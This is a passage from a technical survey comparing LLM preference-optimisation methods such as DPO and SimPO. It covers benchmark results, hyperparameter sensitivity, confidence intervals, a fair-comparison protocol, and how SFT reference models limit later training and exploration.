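| | Arena-Hard | 3.3 | 15.9 | 23.4 |
| Llama-3-Instruct, PairRM | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 26.0 | 40.3 | 44.7 |
| | AlpacaEval 2, raw | 25.3 | 37.9 | 40.5 |
| | Arena-Hard | 22.3 | 32.6 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3-Instruct, ArmoRM | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 26.0 | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| | AlpacaEval 2, raw | 25.3 | 47.5 | 47.5 |
| | Arena-Hard | 22.3 | 35.2 | 36.5 |

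DPO and SimPO both start from the model in the SFT column, so the table compares SFT-then-DPO with SFT-then-SimPO. "SFT" is a loose label for the Instruct model, which is Meta's released chat model and may already have had preference training.

With the original labels, DPO improved on the starting model's length-controlled win rate by about three quarters as much as SimPO did, in both the Base and Instruct settings. SimPO's win rate was 3.8 points higher than DPO's in the Base setting and 4.4 points higher in the Instruct setting.

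Meng and colleagues conclude that algorithms differ less when the starting model is strong and the preference data are better. Their results only partly support this. With ArmoRM labels, SimPO's lead over DPO in raw win rate fell from 2.6 points to zero, but its length-controlled lead grew from 4.4 to 5.5 points. The length correction favoured SimPO because its answers averaged 1,777 characters to DPO's 2,000, so the two methods are tied if longer answers are acceptable.

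SimPO training also moved Gemma-2-9B-it from 36th to 25th place on Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by human votes. That was the highest place of any model with fewer than 10 billion parameters at the time. This shows that people preferred the SimPO model to the original, but not that they would have preferred it to a DPO model.

The same recipe's score can differ between papers by more than the gap between DPO and SimPO. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) reports a length-controlled win rate of 24.3% for DPO on Llama-3-Base, which is 6.1 points above the DPO score in the 2024 table and also above that table's SimPO score.

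The same trained model can get very different scores in different evaluations. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) re-evaluated models released with the SimPO paper, including two trained with KTO. Those two scored 4.3% and 5.0%, while the SimPO paper reported 13.1% and 14.2% for KTO in its two Base settings. The weights had not changed, so the difference must come from the evaluation, perhaps from the judge or the sampling settings. It is therefore not fair to compare a DPO score from one paper with a SimPO score from another.

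### Later comparisons with tuned settings

Gorbatovski and colleagues trained the same SFT model with eight different preference losses, trying at least six values of β and four learning rates for each loss. The table gives the Arena-Hard win rates for Llama 3.1 8B, whose SFT model scored 2.6%.

| Pairwise loss | Win rate | Pointwise loss | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 21.5% | APO-Zero | 17.3% |
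| ORPO | 20.9% | Cal-DPO | 15.2% |
| IPO | 19.1% | NCA | 15.1% |
| DPO | 19.0% | ASFT | 13.5% |

They conclude that the other methods perform no better than DPO after tuning. SimPO and ORPO are slightly ahead of DPO here, but each score's 95% interval extends about two points either way, so the order of the four pairwise losses could be due to chance. On Mistral 7B, SimPO had the best Arena-Hard score and IPO the best length-controlled score on AlpacaEval 2. On Reddit summaries with a 3-billion-parameter model, DPO won 91.2% of comparisons and SimPO 91.6%, compared with 35.6% for SFT.

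The gap between the table's two halves, pairwise and pointwise losses, is clearer. A pairwise loss depends only on the difference between the chosen and rejected answers' scores, while a pointwise loss raises the chosen answer's score and lowers the rejected one's separately. The pairwise losses averaged 20.1% and the pointwise ones 15.3%. Of the 70 ways to split the eight methods into two groups of four, this split gave the largest gap on each 8B metric (p = 0.014).

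Adding the same amount to both scores of a pair changes a pointwise loss but not a pairwise one. Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that pointwise losses use some of the model's capacity on these shifts, leaving less for pairs that are hard to rank. They expect this to matter most on tasks the model finds moderately hard, which would explain why they saw little difference at 3 billion parameters. DPO and SimPO are pairwise, so they don't have this drawback.

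Geng and colleagues also compared DPO and SimPO on identical data in their delta learning experiments. They repeated their main DPO run with SimPO, on preference pairs in which a 3B model's response is chosen over a 1.5B model's. For SimPO, they searched two dataset sizes, four learning rates and four combinations of β and γ.

| | SFT | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 11 benchmarks | 57.2 | 63.4 | 62.4 |
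| AlpacaEval 2 | 12.2 | 36.1 | 28.4 |
| MATH | 31.2 | 42.6 | 40.6 |
| GSM8K | 76.0 | 83.4 | 81.8 |
| IFEval | 71.3 | 78.6 | 77.8 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) | 69.2 | 69.4 | 70.6 |
| HumanEval+ (code) | 79.8 | 81.7 | 82.6 |

AlpacaEval 2 accounts for 0.7 points of DPO's one-point lead. On the other ten benchmarks, DPO leads by 0.3 points on average. According to Geng and colleagues, the developers of Tülu 3 had also found slightly smaller gains with SimPO.

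DPO's 7.7-point lead on AlpacaEval 2 reverses the 2024 result. This may be partly because the chosen answers here were shorter on average than the rejected ones (709 tokens versus 777), so DPO was less likely to train the model to favor longer answers. Learning rates may also have contributed, since the highest one tried for SimPO, $3 \times 10^{-7}$, was the lowest in the 2024 search.

A third comparison uses an external reward that a program can check. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025) trained Tülu 3's 8B SFT model on LeetCode programming problems, where the reward is the share of test cases the generated code passes.

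| Training after the SFT stage | Average share of tests passed |
|---|---|
| None | 20.9% ± 0.5 |
| More SFT, on correct solutions | 18.8% ± 1.1 |
| SimPO | 22.3% ± 1.4 |
| REBEL | 26.1% ± 1.8 |
| DPO | 30.2% ± 1.4 |
| QRPO | 32.7% ± 1.0 |

DPO gained 9.3 points, while SimPO gained only 1.4, which is within the uncertainty. More SFT on correct programs didn't help. QRPO's first place needs independent confirmation because the paper introduces that method, but there was no obvious incentive to favor either DPO or SimPO.

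QRPO and REBEL also use information that preference pairs discard. DPO and SimPO treat a pair of programs that pass 10% and 20% of the tests the same as a pair in which one program passes none and the other passes all. REBEL fits the difference in reward between two answers, while QRPO fits each answer's reward rank among samples from the reference model. QRPO again did best when Matrenok and colleagues compared the methods on chat, using reward-model scores and AlpacaEval 2, with more than 200 training settings for each method.

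### A 2026 comparison across model sizes

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) tested whether the ranking of methods holds at different model sizes. The study trained Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on GSM8K maths problems. SFT used the dataset's solutions, while the preference pairs came from the models' own answers. Strict scoring requires the final answer in a set format, and flexible scoring accepts it in other forms. All figures are accuracy in per cent.

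| | 0.5B, strict | 1.5B, strict | 3B, strict | 3B, flexible | 7B, strict | 7B, flexible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 19.6 | 31.2 | 10.7 | 62.9 | 75.8 | not given |
| SFT | 34.0 | 54.4 | 18.4 | 44.3 | 76.4 | 80.3 |
| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 14.4 | 42.9 | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| SimPO | 26.1 | 38.7 | 6.9 | 40.6 | 85.8 | 81.0 |

On the strict scores, SimPO is the worst of the three up to 3B and the best at 7B. Li calls this a complete inversion of the ranking and recommends SimPO for models of 7B and above, but the evidence for that advice is weak.

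The first is the scoring rule. With flexible scoring, DPO leads SimPO by 4.0 points at 7B, and SimPO is barely ahead of SFT. Li attributes SimPO's high strict score to unusually good formatting. Another possible cause is text after the answer, because the flexible rule in the evaluation software normally takes the last number in the output. A correct, properly formatted answer followed by other numbers would pass the strict test and fail the flexible one. Reading a sample of the outputs would show whether this happened.

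The 3B results depend even more on the scoring rule. Under strict scoring, SFT and DPO improved the model, but under flexible scoring all three methods made it much worse.

SimPO's settings were also far from the recommended ones. The appendix lists β = 0.1 and γ = 0.5, while Meng and colleagues recommend a β of 2.0 to 2.5. The ratio γ/β was therefore 5, compared with 0.12 to 0.80 in their 2024 paper. At a ratio of 5, the typical token probability of the chosen answer must be about 150 times that of the rejected one for the loss on a pair to fall to 0.69.

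A β this small also changes which pairs the training concentrates on. The weight of a pair in SimPO's gradient is $\sigma(\gamma - \beta d)$, where $d$ is the chosen answer's lead in average log-probability per token:

| Lead of the chosen answer, $d$ | Weight at β = 2, γ = 1 | Weight at β = 0.1, γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| 0 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.57 |

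With the usual settings, a pair stops affecting training once the model separates the two answers well, whereas with Li's settings it keeps nearly its full weight. This could explain SimPO's poor result at 1.5B, where strict and flexible scores nearly agree, so formatting is not the cause. The settings alone can't explain the change in ranking, because the 7B run used the same values.

The 7B result has also had little replication. Li found that a software fault had given every run the same data order regardless of seed, so repeated runs were mostly exact copies. Li fixed the fault and repeated the runs at 1.5B and 3B, but not at 7B. SimPO's strict lead over DPO at 7B is 2.0 points on 1,319 problems, and each score has a standard error of about one point. The 7B runs also used LoRA, while the main runs at smaller sizes trained all the weights. LoRA and full training gave similar scores at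 3B, so LoRA is an unlikely but possible explanation for the change in ranking.

Li also trained 1.5B models with 20 preference methods, using five seeds for each method. No variant beat standard DPO after correcting for 19 comparisons, and SimPO was significantly worse, by 11.5 points. The paper states that each method used its published default settings, but the β of 0.1 listed for SimPO doesn't match SimPO's published default. The test could also detect only large differences, so the other variants aren't necessarily equal to DPO. ORPO, for example, scored 4.1 points above DPO but still missed the corrected threshold.

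The comparison of SFT with DPO is more useful because it doesn't depend on SimPO's settings. SFT on worked solutions matched DPO at 0.5B and beat it by 5.3 points at 1.5B. At 7B, DPO beat SFT under both scoring rules. All the models were already instruction-tuned, so the results compare SFT and DPO as a further training stage and don't show whether a base model needs SFT. The differences were limited to the training task. At 1.5B, the trained models differed by 19.3 points on GSM8K but by only 0.5 on the harder MATH benchmark.

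### Why reward and win rate can disagree

Implicit rewards can't be used to compare recipes, because each loss defines its own scale. In the earlier example pair, the same policy had a reward difference of 0.6 under DPO and −0.6 under SimPO. Doubling β would double both numbers without changing any of the model's answers.

Scores from an external reward model put the recipes on one scale, but their average can rank two models differently from a win rate. Suppose a model's answers score 0.5 above the opponent's on nine prompts and 6 below on the tenth. Its average reward is 0.15 lower than the opponent's. But a judge whose verdicts follow the Bradley-Terry model would prefer its answer 62% of the time on the nine prompts and almost never on the tenth, for a win rate of 56%. The measures disagree because one terrible answer can lower the average reward a lot but can lose only one comparison.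 Which measure is better depends on how much harm a terrible answer would do.

Reward models also make mistakes, and choosing the highest-scoring answer tends to select one whose score is too high. If five answers are equally good and the reward model's errors have a standard deviation of 1, the top score will be about 1.2 too high on average. Preference training can teach the policy to produce whatever features caused these errors. The errors will then appear as improvement in an evaluation that uses the same reward model.

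The best-known bias of the judges used for win rates is a preference for longer answers. The choice of benchmark alone can change which recipe comes first. On Mistral-Instruct, Meng and colleagues found that CPO beat SimPO on Arena-Hard, 22.6% to 21.0%, with answers about 50% longer. On AlpacaEval 2, SimPO won 32.1% to 23.8% after length control.

The same bias can enter through the training labels. When Geng and colleagues replaced their labels based on model size with GPT-4o's choices, the trained model's answers became about 200 characters longer and its AlpacaEval 2 score was lower. They suspect that GPT-4o preferred longer answers and that AlpacaEval's length correction penalised the model for them. Matrenok and colleagues found that SimPO shortened answers overall but, like DPO, left a strong length bias, whereas QRPO and REBEL did not.

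As the earlier learning-rate test showed, chat win rates can also rise while other abilities get worse. In all four of the original settings in the SimPO paper, both preference methods raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2, but accuracy on GSM8K mostly fell:

| GSM8K accuracy | SFT | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | 28.1% | 21.8% | 22.2% |
| Mistral-Instruct | 40.5% | 40.3% | 35.3% |
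| Llama-3-Base | 46.3% | 38.7% | 31.5% |
| Llama-3-Instruct | 68.7% | 49.8% | 50.7% |

Meng and colleagues suggest possible causes, including the training data, the hyperparameters and a mismatch in chat templates. By contrast, Llama-3-Instruct's score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, rose from 51.7% to 59.0% with DPO and 60.7% with SimPO.

### What SFT and DPO optimise instead of win rate

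In *Preference learning made easy*, Zhang and Ranganath (2025) argue that win rate is the right measure for judging models trained on preferences. They prove that a measure based on preference data alone must be a form of win rate if it reflects both which answers people prefer and how often the model writes each answer. Reward accuracy does not meet both conditions because it gives full weight to answers the model would almost never write.

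They then prove that a lower DPO loss doesn't guarantee a higher win rate. The earlier three-answer example shows how this can happen. The reference model gave $y_1$, $y_2$ and $y_3$ probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, and a policy with probabilities of 0.2, 0 and 0.8 had zero DPO loss.

Suppose people prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$ and $y_2$ to $y_3$, and a tie counts as half a win. Against a random answer from the reference model, $y_1$ wins 85% of the time and $y_3$ wins 25%. The policy's win rate is $0.2 \times 0.85 + 0.8 \times 0.25 = 0.37$. DPO has reduced the loss from 0.69 to zero, but it has also reduced the win rate from 50% to 37%.

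Sampling new answers during training would reveal the problem with $y_3$, but the DPO loss would still measure how well the policy's implicit reward predicts the judge's choices, rather than how often the judge chooses the policy's answers (the win rate). Zhang and Ranganath therefore recommend picking DPO checkpoints by win rate instead of validation loss.

SFT on chosen answers has a further limit, because even a perfect fit to the data may fall short of the best possible win rate. If both answers in each pair come from the starting model, the fully trained SFT model's win rate against that starting model is

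$$\text{win rate} = \frac{1}{2} + 2\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Var}_y\, q(x,y)\big]$$

where $q(x,y)$ is the chance that answer $y$ beats another random answer from the starting model, and the variance is over the starting model's answers to prompt $x$.

Suppose the starting model writes good and bad answers equally often, and good always beats bad. Then $q$ is 0.75 for the good answer and 0.25 for the bad one. The variance is 0.0625, which gives SFT a win rate of 62.5%. A model that always wrote the good answer would win 75% of the time. SFT falls short because some pairs contain two bad answers, and one of them has to be the chosen answer.

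If a judge can rank a model's many possible answers strictly from best to worst, SFT's win rate is limited to about 67%. This limit rises when training keeps only the best of many samples, and it doesn't apply when the chosen answers come from a stronger model. The formula also shows that varied answers help, because choosing between equally good answers can't improve anything.

In theory, reinforcement learning should beat both SFT and DPO, since its objective is a form of win rate under the Bradley-Terry model. Zhang and Ranganath tested this with Pythia-2.8B on two preference datasets, using one judge model to label the pairs and score the results. On one dataset, OpenAssistant, SFT improved about as much as the theory predicted, and so did DPO with a larger β. Reinforcement learning fell well short of its predicted win rate, even when the judge itself supplied the reward. Among the reinforcement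 learning variants, the amount by which training reduced the loss predicted win rate better than the choice of objective or β did. A method with a better objective can still produce a lower win rate if it is harder to optimise, which is one reason to measure recipes instead of ranking them by theory.

### A protocol for a fair comparison

1. Start every recipe from the same SFT checkpoint and use the same prompts and pairs. Include the SFT model itself, and a version with more SFT on the chosen answers. Without this control, a gain from better answers can look like a gain from the preference loss.

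2. Give each method the same number of search runs, over ranges that suit its own loss. For SimPO, search β and γ/β. Copying DPO's β would repeat the problem with the 2026 scale study.

3. Choose settings and checkpoints on separate development prompts, and run the final benchmark only once per recipe. If 24 settings are equally good and each score has an independent standard error of 1.2 points, the best of them will look about 2.3 points better than it is. Shared prompts reduce this effect but don't remove it.

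4. Train the best setting of each recipe with at least three seeds. Check that the training losses differ between seeds, which would have exposed the data-order fault in Li's runs.

5. Use the same chat template, length limit and sampling temperature for all models. Meng and colleagues chose the temperature for Llama-3-Base by testing five values with DPO, then used it for every method. A small search for each method on the development prompts would also be fair, as long as the final report gives the values.

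6. Have the judge compare DPO and SimPO answers directly, in both orders, as well as comparing each with a fixed opponent. Use a judge that didn't label the training pairs. Report raw and length-controlled win rates alongside average answer length.

7. Add scores from an independent reward model and at least one test with checkable answers. For mathematics, report strict and flexible scoring, and read the answers on which they disagree.

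### A confidence interval for 805 prompts

AlpacaEval 2 has 805 prompts, enough to detect a difference of about five points but often not one of two or three. For Llama-3-Base, Meng and colleagues give raw win rates of 20.3% for SimPO and 15.5% for DPO, with standard errors of 1.2 and 1.1 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction:

$$20.3 \pm 1.96 \times 1.2 = 17.9 \text{ to } 22.7$$

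The corresponding interval for DPO is 13.3 to 17.7. If the judge gave only yes-or-no verdicts, SimPO's standard error would be $\sqrt{0.203 \times 0.797 / 805}$, or 1.4 points. The actual error is lower because AlpacaEval averages the judge's probabilities, which vary less than ones and zeros.

To compare the two recipes, it is better to calculate an interval for the difference than to check whether the separate intervals overlap. The standard error of the difference is

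$$s_{\text{diff}} = \sqrt{s_A^2 + s_B^2 - 2\rho\, s_A s_B}$$

where ρ is the correlation between the two models' results across prompts. With ρ = 0, it is 1.6 points, and SimPO's lead of 4.8 points has an interval of 1.6 to 8.0. Both models answer the same prompts, so the correlation is probably positive. At ρ = 0.5, the interval narrows to between 2.5 and 7.1. Someone with the verdicts for each prompt doesn't need to guess ρ. They can subtract one model's result from the other's on every prompt and calculate the standard error of those 805 differences.

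The same calculation gives a less certain result for Llama-3-Instruct with PairRM labels. SimPO leads by 2.6 points in raw win rate, and each model's win rate has a standard error of 1.4. The interval is −1.3 to 6.5 at ρ = 0 and −0.1 to 5.3 at ρ = 0.5. Both intervals include zero, so this comparison alone doesn't show which model has the higher raw win rate.

These intervals apply to two particular trained models and leave out the variation between training runs. If a new seed typically moved each recipe's score by one point, the Llama-3-Base interval at ρ = 0 would widen to between 0.6 and 9.0. Using more prompts would not reduce the variation between runs, and would reduce the rest of the uncertainty only slowly. With ρ = 0.5, measuring the difference between two such models to within one point would take about 4,100 prompts, five times as many as AlpacaEval 2 has.

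## How an SFT stage can restrict later training

The comparisons of DPO and SimPO so far mostly started both methods from the same SFT checkpoint. They show which method improves that checkpoint more, but not whether starting from it keeps later training from reaching some good answers. SFT makes answers similar to its examples more likely, so it can make other good answers less likely. How much this matters depends on how the next stage uses the SFT model.

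### Three roles of the SFT model

The SFT model can supply the starting weights, serve as the frozen reference model, and write the answers that a judge then labels. The later methods use it differently:

| Method | Starting weights | Reference model | Source of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | SFT model | Usually the SFT model | Other models, or the SFT model once before training |
| Offline SimPO | SFT model | None | Other models, or the SFT model once before training |
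| Online DPO and PPO | SFT model | Usually the SFT model | SFT model at first, then the updated policy |

The starting weights matter for every method, because training takes a limited number of small steps and may stop before the weights have changed much. The reference model determines which policy DPO would reach with perfect training. An answer can be labeled only if the source of answers produces it.

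A developer can choose a different model for each role. For example, offline DPO can start from the SFT weights, use another model as its reference and train on answers from GPT-4. The claim that SFT limits exploration is therefore too vague to test unless someone specifies which role causes the limit.

### An example with four answers

Suppose a prompt has four possible answers, with rewards from 0 for A to 4 for D. A narrow SFT stage has taught the model to write C, which is a decent answer, and has nearly removed D, which is the best one. The closed-form optimum derived earlier multiplies each reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to sum to one:

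| | A | B | C | D | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | |
| Base model | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1.10 |
| Narrow SFT model | 0.01 | 0.28 | 0.709 | 0.001 | 1.70 |
| Optimum at β = 1, base reference | 0.049 | 0.100 | 0.181 | 0.670 | 3.14 |
| Optimum at β = 1, SFT reference | 0.002 | 0.126 | 0.864 | 0.009 | 1.89 |
| Optimum at β = 0.25, base reference | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.999 | 4.00 |
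| Optimum at β = 0.25, SFT reference | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.192 | 0.807 | 3.61 |

SFT raised the mean reward from 1.10 to 1.70, so a developer who tested the two models would pick the SFT model. But at β = 1, the best policy reaches only 1.89 with the SFT model as reference, compared with 3.14 with the base model. D's higher reward multiplies its odds against C by $e^2$, or 7.4, but the SFT model writes C 709 times as often as D, so the best policy still strongly favors C.

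A smaller β removes most of the difference. D overtakes C once $2/\beta$ exceeds the logarithm of the ratio of C's probability to D's under the reference model. This happens when β is below 0.30 with the SFT reference and below 2.9 with the base reference. But a smaller β also magnifies mistakes in the reward. If a judge overrates a bad answer by 1, that answer's odds under the optimal policy are multiplied by 2.7 at β = 1 and by 55 at β = 0.25.

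DPO runs commonly use a β of 0.1 or less, which would make the SFT reference nearly harmless in this example. The reference can be harder to overcome in real cases, because the log-probabilities of two long answers may differ by tens of units, compared with 6.6 for C and D, and a normal training run stops well short of the optimum.

The starting weights don't appear in this formula. With the base model as reference and β = 1, the optimum is 3.14 whether training starts from the SFT weights or the base weights. The policy that starts from the SFT weights has to move further to reach it, because it begins with D at 0.001.

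If other models wrote the preference pairs, the SFT model affects SimPO training only through the starting parameters. Suppose D is chosen over C in a pair, and both are 20 tokens long. With β = 2 and γ = 1, the weight on this pair in SimPO's gradient is 0.84 when training starts from the narrow SFT model and 0.74 when it starts from the base model. The weight falls to 0.5 only when D is about 22,000 times as likely as C. SimPO's loss therefore keeps pushing the model toward D from either starting point, as long as D is in the data.

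When training uses fresh samples, the policy must generate D before the judge can compare it with other answers. Eight samples from the base model include D 57% of the time, compared with 0.8% for the SFT model. Until D appears, the judge compares only A, B and C, and its labels favour C. Training can then raise C's probability further, although it might also raise D's indirectly if D resembles the winning answers.

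SFT can also raise the probability of an answer that the base model rarely gives. Suppose a weaker base model gives the four answers probabilities of 0.50, 0.30, 0.199 and 0.001, and SFT on examples of D changes them to 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10. At β = 1, the optimum is 1.40 with the base reference and 3.14 with the SFT reference. The chance of seeing D at least once in eight samples rises from 0.8% to 57%.

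*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) reports a real case of this kind on one competition maths problem. Reinforcement learning reached about 85% accuracy after SFT had taught the model the correct derivation, compared with about 10% from the unmodified model. Both the formula and the sampling odds favour whichever model gives the best answers more probability, whether it is a base model or an SFT model.

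### When DPO's gradient fades too early

The reference model also affects how hard DPO pushes on each pair during training. In *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, Yuan, Yu and colleagues describe a problem that they call premature satisfaction. Let $m$ be the chosen answer's log-probability minus the rejected one's, measured under the policy ($m_\theta$) or the reference ($m_{\text{ref}}$). In this notation, the weight in DPO's gradient given earlier is

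$$w = \sigma\big(-\beta\,(m_\theta - m_{\text{ref}})\big)$$

In their example, β = 1, $m_{\text{ref}} = -3$ and $m_\theta = -1$. The reference model makes the chosen answer about 20 times less likely than the rejected one, and training has reduced this ratio to 2.7. The rejected answer is still more likely, but the weight has dropped from 0.5 to 0.119. Without the reference term, the weight would be 0.73.

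A narrow SFT reference makes this worse. For the pair in which D beats C, $m_{\text{ref}}$ is −6.6. At β = 1, the weight falls to the same 0.119 when the policy still generates C 96 times as often as D.

The size of the effect depends on β. At β = 0.01, the policy's margin must improve by 200 for the weight to drop to 0.119, so only pairs with very large improvements lose this much weight.

Yuan and colleagues used three versions of Llama-3-8B as reference models and measured how often each gave the rejected answer in the UltraFeedback training data a higher log-probability than the chosen one. Stronger models did so less often, but even one already trained with SimPO did so in about 45% of pairs. These were total log-probabilities, which are lower for longer answers, so some of these pairs may be counted only because the chosen answer is longer.

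Their fix, Hybrid-DPO (HyPO), replaces $m_{\text{ref}}$ with $\max(0, m_{\text{ref}})$. If the reference ranks a pair correctly, the loss is the same as DPO's. If it ranks the pair wrongly, HyPO sets the reference margin to zero, so the weight depends only on the policy's own margin. In the numerical example, the weight becomes 0.73.

On the D and C pair, the change affects which model minimizes the loss as well as the speed of training. Suppose many people label this pair and 88% prefer D, as the Bradley-Terry model predicts for a reward gap of 2. At β = 1, the DPO loss is lowest when C is still 96 times as likely as D, whereas the HyPO loss is lowest when D is several times as likely as C.

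Yuan and colleagues' main results combine this clip with two other changes. They use a SimPO-trained model as the reference, and they subtract a fixed margin of 10 from every pair. The scores below are AlpacaEval 2 win rates for Llama-3-Base:

| | Length-controlled | Raw |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 24.3% | 21.9% |
| HyPO, clip only | 28.8% | 28.5% |
| SimPO | 30.7% | 26.2% |
| HyPO with all three changes | 34.7% | 33.6% |

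The clip alone is the fair test of the idea because it leaves the SFT reference and the other settings unchanged. It also raised the share of held-out pairs in which the chosen answer was more probable than the rejected one, from 55.9% to 60.4%. In a direct comparison, the judge preferred HyPO's answers to DPO's 55.9% of the time. The two training runs took 7.1 and 7.2 hours.

The paper's headline figure, an average relative improvement of 41.2% over DPO, is for the full recipe. In the ablation on the Base and Instruct versions of Llama-3, that recipe beat DPO by an average of 8.9 points, and the clip contributed 4.7 of them. The full recipe also requires a separate SimPO run to produce the reference, and the training times don't include that run.

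HyPO relies on the labels being right. When a label is wrong and the reference model ranks the pair correctly, DPO's fading weight offers some protection, which HyPO removes. On a noisy dataset, it would be sensible to read a sample of the pairs where the reference model's ranking differs from the label before using the clip.

### What offline and online training require of the reference

Coverage extends the four-answer example to a general theory. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, define it through the ratio between a policy's probability for an answer and the reference model's. Their strongest condition, global coverage, puts one limit on this ratio for every prompt, answer and policy:

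$$\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \le C$$

A policy can put all its probability on the answer that the reference model is least likely to generate, so $C$ must be at least one divided by the smallest reference probability. This minimum is 10 for the base model in the example and 1,000 for the narrow SFT model.

Song and colleagues prove that DPO can't guarantee a good policy without global coverage. Their proof uses three answers, of which the reference model writes only the first two. Suppose DPO sets the rewards of those two too low by just 0.01. At β = 0.1, their probabilities are multiplied by $e^{-0.1}$, and the remaining 9.5% goes to the unlabelled third answer, whatever its quality. The policy's KL divergence from the reference is then infinite, even though DPO is derived from an objective that penalizes this divergence.

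For a real language model, the smallest reference probability is above zero but extremely small. There are about $10^{90}$ possible answers of just 20 tokens, so at least one has a probability of $10^{-90}$ or less. If the model could become any policy, $C$ would be too large for the guarantee to be useful. When DPO works in practice, it must be because the network generalises sensibly from the labelled answers to the others.

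Online reinforcement learning needs less coverage, because it measures the KL penalty on fresh samples from the policy. If the policy starts to write strange answers, those answers appear in the samples and the penalty rises. Song and colleagues show that with rewards between $-R$ and $R$, the trained policy stays within a KL divergence of $2R/\beta$ from the reference, so only policies within that distance need coverage. The ratio can still be exponentially large for some of these policies, so this weaker condition is not always easy to meet.

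"Online" here means using fresh answers without new human labels, so the reward model in this analysis learns from the same fixed pairs as DPO. Song and colleagues tested whether fresh answers help even without scores, by adding a KL penalty on unlabelled samples to the DPO loss. Their method is also called HyPO but is unrelated to the clip. On Reddit summaries with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, it raised the win rate from 44.4% to 50.5% over three seeds and lowered the KL divergence from 69 to 49.

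Good generalisation can make up for missing coverage. Song and colleagues give an example of three answers, where the second answer's features are halfway between those of the first and the third. If the data show only that people prefer the second answer to the first, DPO raises the probability of the third the most, because its features lie further in the same direction. Starting from equal probabilities, a large enough update gives the three answers 9%, 24% and 67%. Both labelled answers become less likely, which is good if the third answer is the best and harmful if it is the worst.

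These results assume that the reference model wrote the answers in the pairs. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* that if another model wrote them, that model's coverage matters instead. A varied dataset such as UltraFeedback can therefore supply good answers that SFT has made rare. In DPO, the SFT model would still influence the result because it serves as the reference model.

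Kim and colleagues also compare how much data offline and on-policy DPO need, using a simplified class of models and a related measure of coverage. Offline DPO needs a number of pairs proportional to $C/\varepsilon^2$ to bring the error down to ε. In on-policy DPO, each round improves the policy's coverage, so the next batch of samples is more informative, and the part of the data requirement that depends on $C$ grows only with the logarithm of $1/\varepsilon$. Reducing the error tenfold multiplies the offline requirement by 100 but adds only a few more on-policy rounds. (The on-policy total also has a $1/\varepsilon^2$ term, but $C$ doesn't multiply it.)

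This result is compatible with the proof by Xie and colleagues, described earlier, that online DPO can fail for an exponentially long time, because the two results cover different stages of the search. Kim and colleagues require the first batch to be large enough for the initial coverage, with a size roughly proportional to $C$, while in Xie and colleagues' example, training has not yet collected that many samples. Sampling from the policy speeds up learning once good answers begin to appear, but it doesn't make the first one appear sooner. Xie and colleagues note that offline DPO also fails on this example when the reference model supplies the pairs.

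Changing the penalty can also reduce how much the offline data must cover. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) uses a chi-squared penalty, which punishes large probability ratios more heavily than KL does. The data then need to cover only the good policy that training is meant to match, rather than every policy it might reach. The penalty protects against overrating unfamiliar answers, but it can't reveal good answers missing from the data.

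### Measuring lost coverage

The validation loss of an SFT run can hide a drop in coverage. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) defines a coverage profile as the share of a target distribution's answers that are at least $N$ times less likely under the model than under the target. If the target always writes D, this share is zero for the base model in the example at any $N$ above 10, but for the narrow SFT model only at $N$ above 1,000. The paper proves that a good coverage profile is necessary and sufficient for best-of-$N$ sampling, which draws $N$ answers and keeps the best, to succeed.

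KL divergence is an average, while the coverage profile describes the extremes. In experiments on a graph-reasoning task, KL divergence from the data kept improving during training while coverage sometimes got worse. At large $N$, coverage also predicted pass@N better than KL divergence did. The checkpoint with the lowest loss therefore isn't always the best starting point for a method that has to find rare answers.

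For most targets, the profile can't be calculated exactly, because nobody knows the true probabilities of the data. Comparing a base model with its SFT version avoids this problem, since both models give probabilities. One can sample answers from the base model, keep those that a judge marks as good, and compute $\log \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)$ for each.

In the four-answer example, this ratio is 40 for A and 100 for D. Only the ratio for D is a problem, because A is a bad answer and SFT is supposed to make bad answers rarer. Ratios for real answers will be much larger, since small differences multiply over hundreds of tokens, and some will reflect a change of format. The comparison is most useful for ranking several SFT checkpoints and for finding good answers to read among those that became rarest.

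### Exploration bonuses

If the best answers are rare, a training method can also search for them deliberately. Most bonuses for this purpose follow a principle called optimism: score an uncertain answer as if it might be very good, so that the policy tries it and finds out. In XPO, the method by Xie and colleagues mentioned earlier, the bonus is one extra term in the DPO loss:

$$\alpha \sum_i \log \pi(\tilde y_i \mid x_i)$$

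The answers $\tilde y_i$ are samples from the reference model, and α sets the strength of the bonus. Training minimises the loss, so the bonus lowers the probability of answers that the reference model often produces. With the narrow SFT reference, 71% of those samples would be C, so the bonus would lower the probability of C the most, leaving more for the other answers, including D.

XPO also builds pairs differently from online DPO, taking one answer from the current policy and the other from the reference model. Xie and colleagues warn that taking both from the policy can stop XPO from exploring properly, even when the reference model has good coverage.

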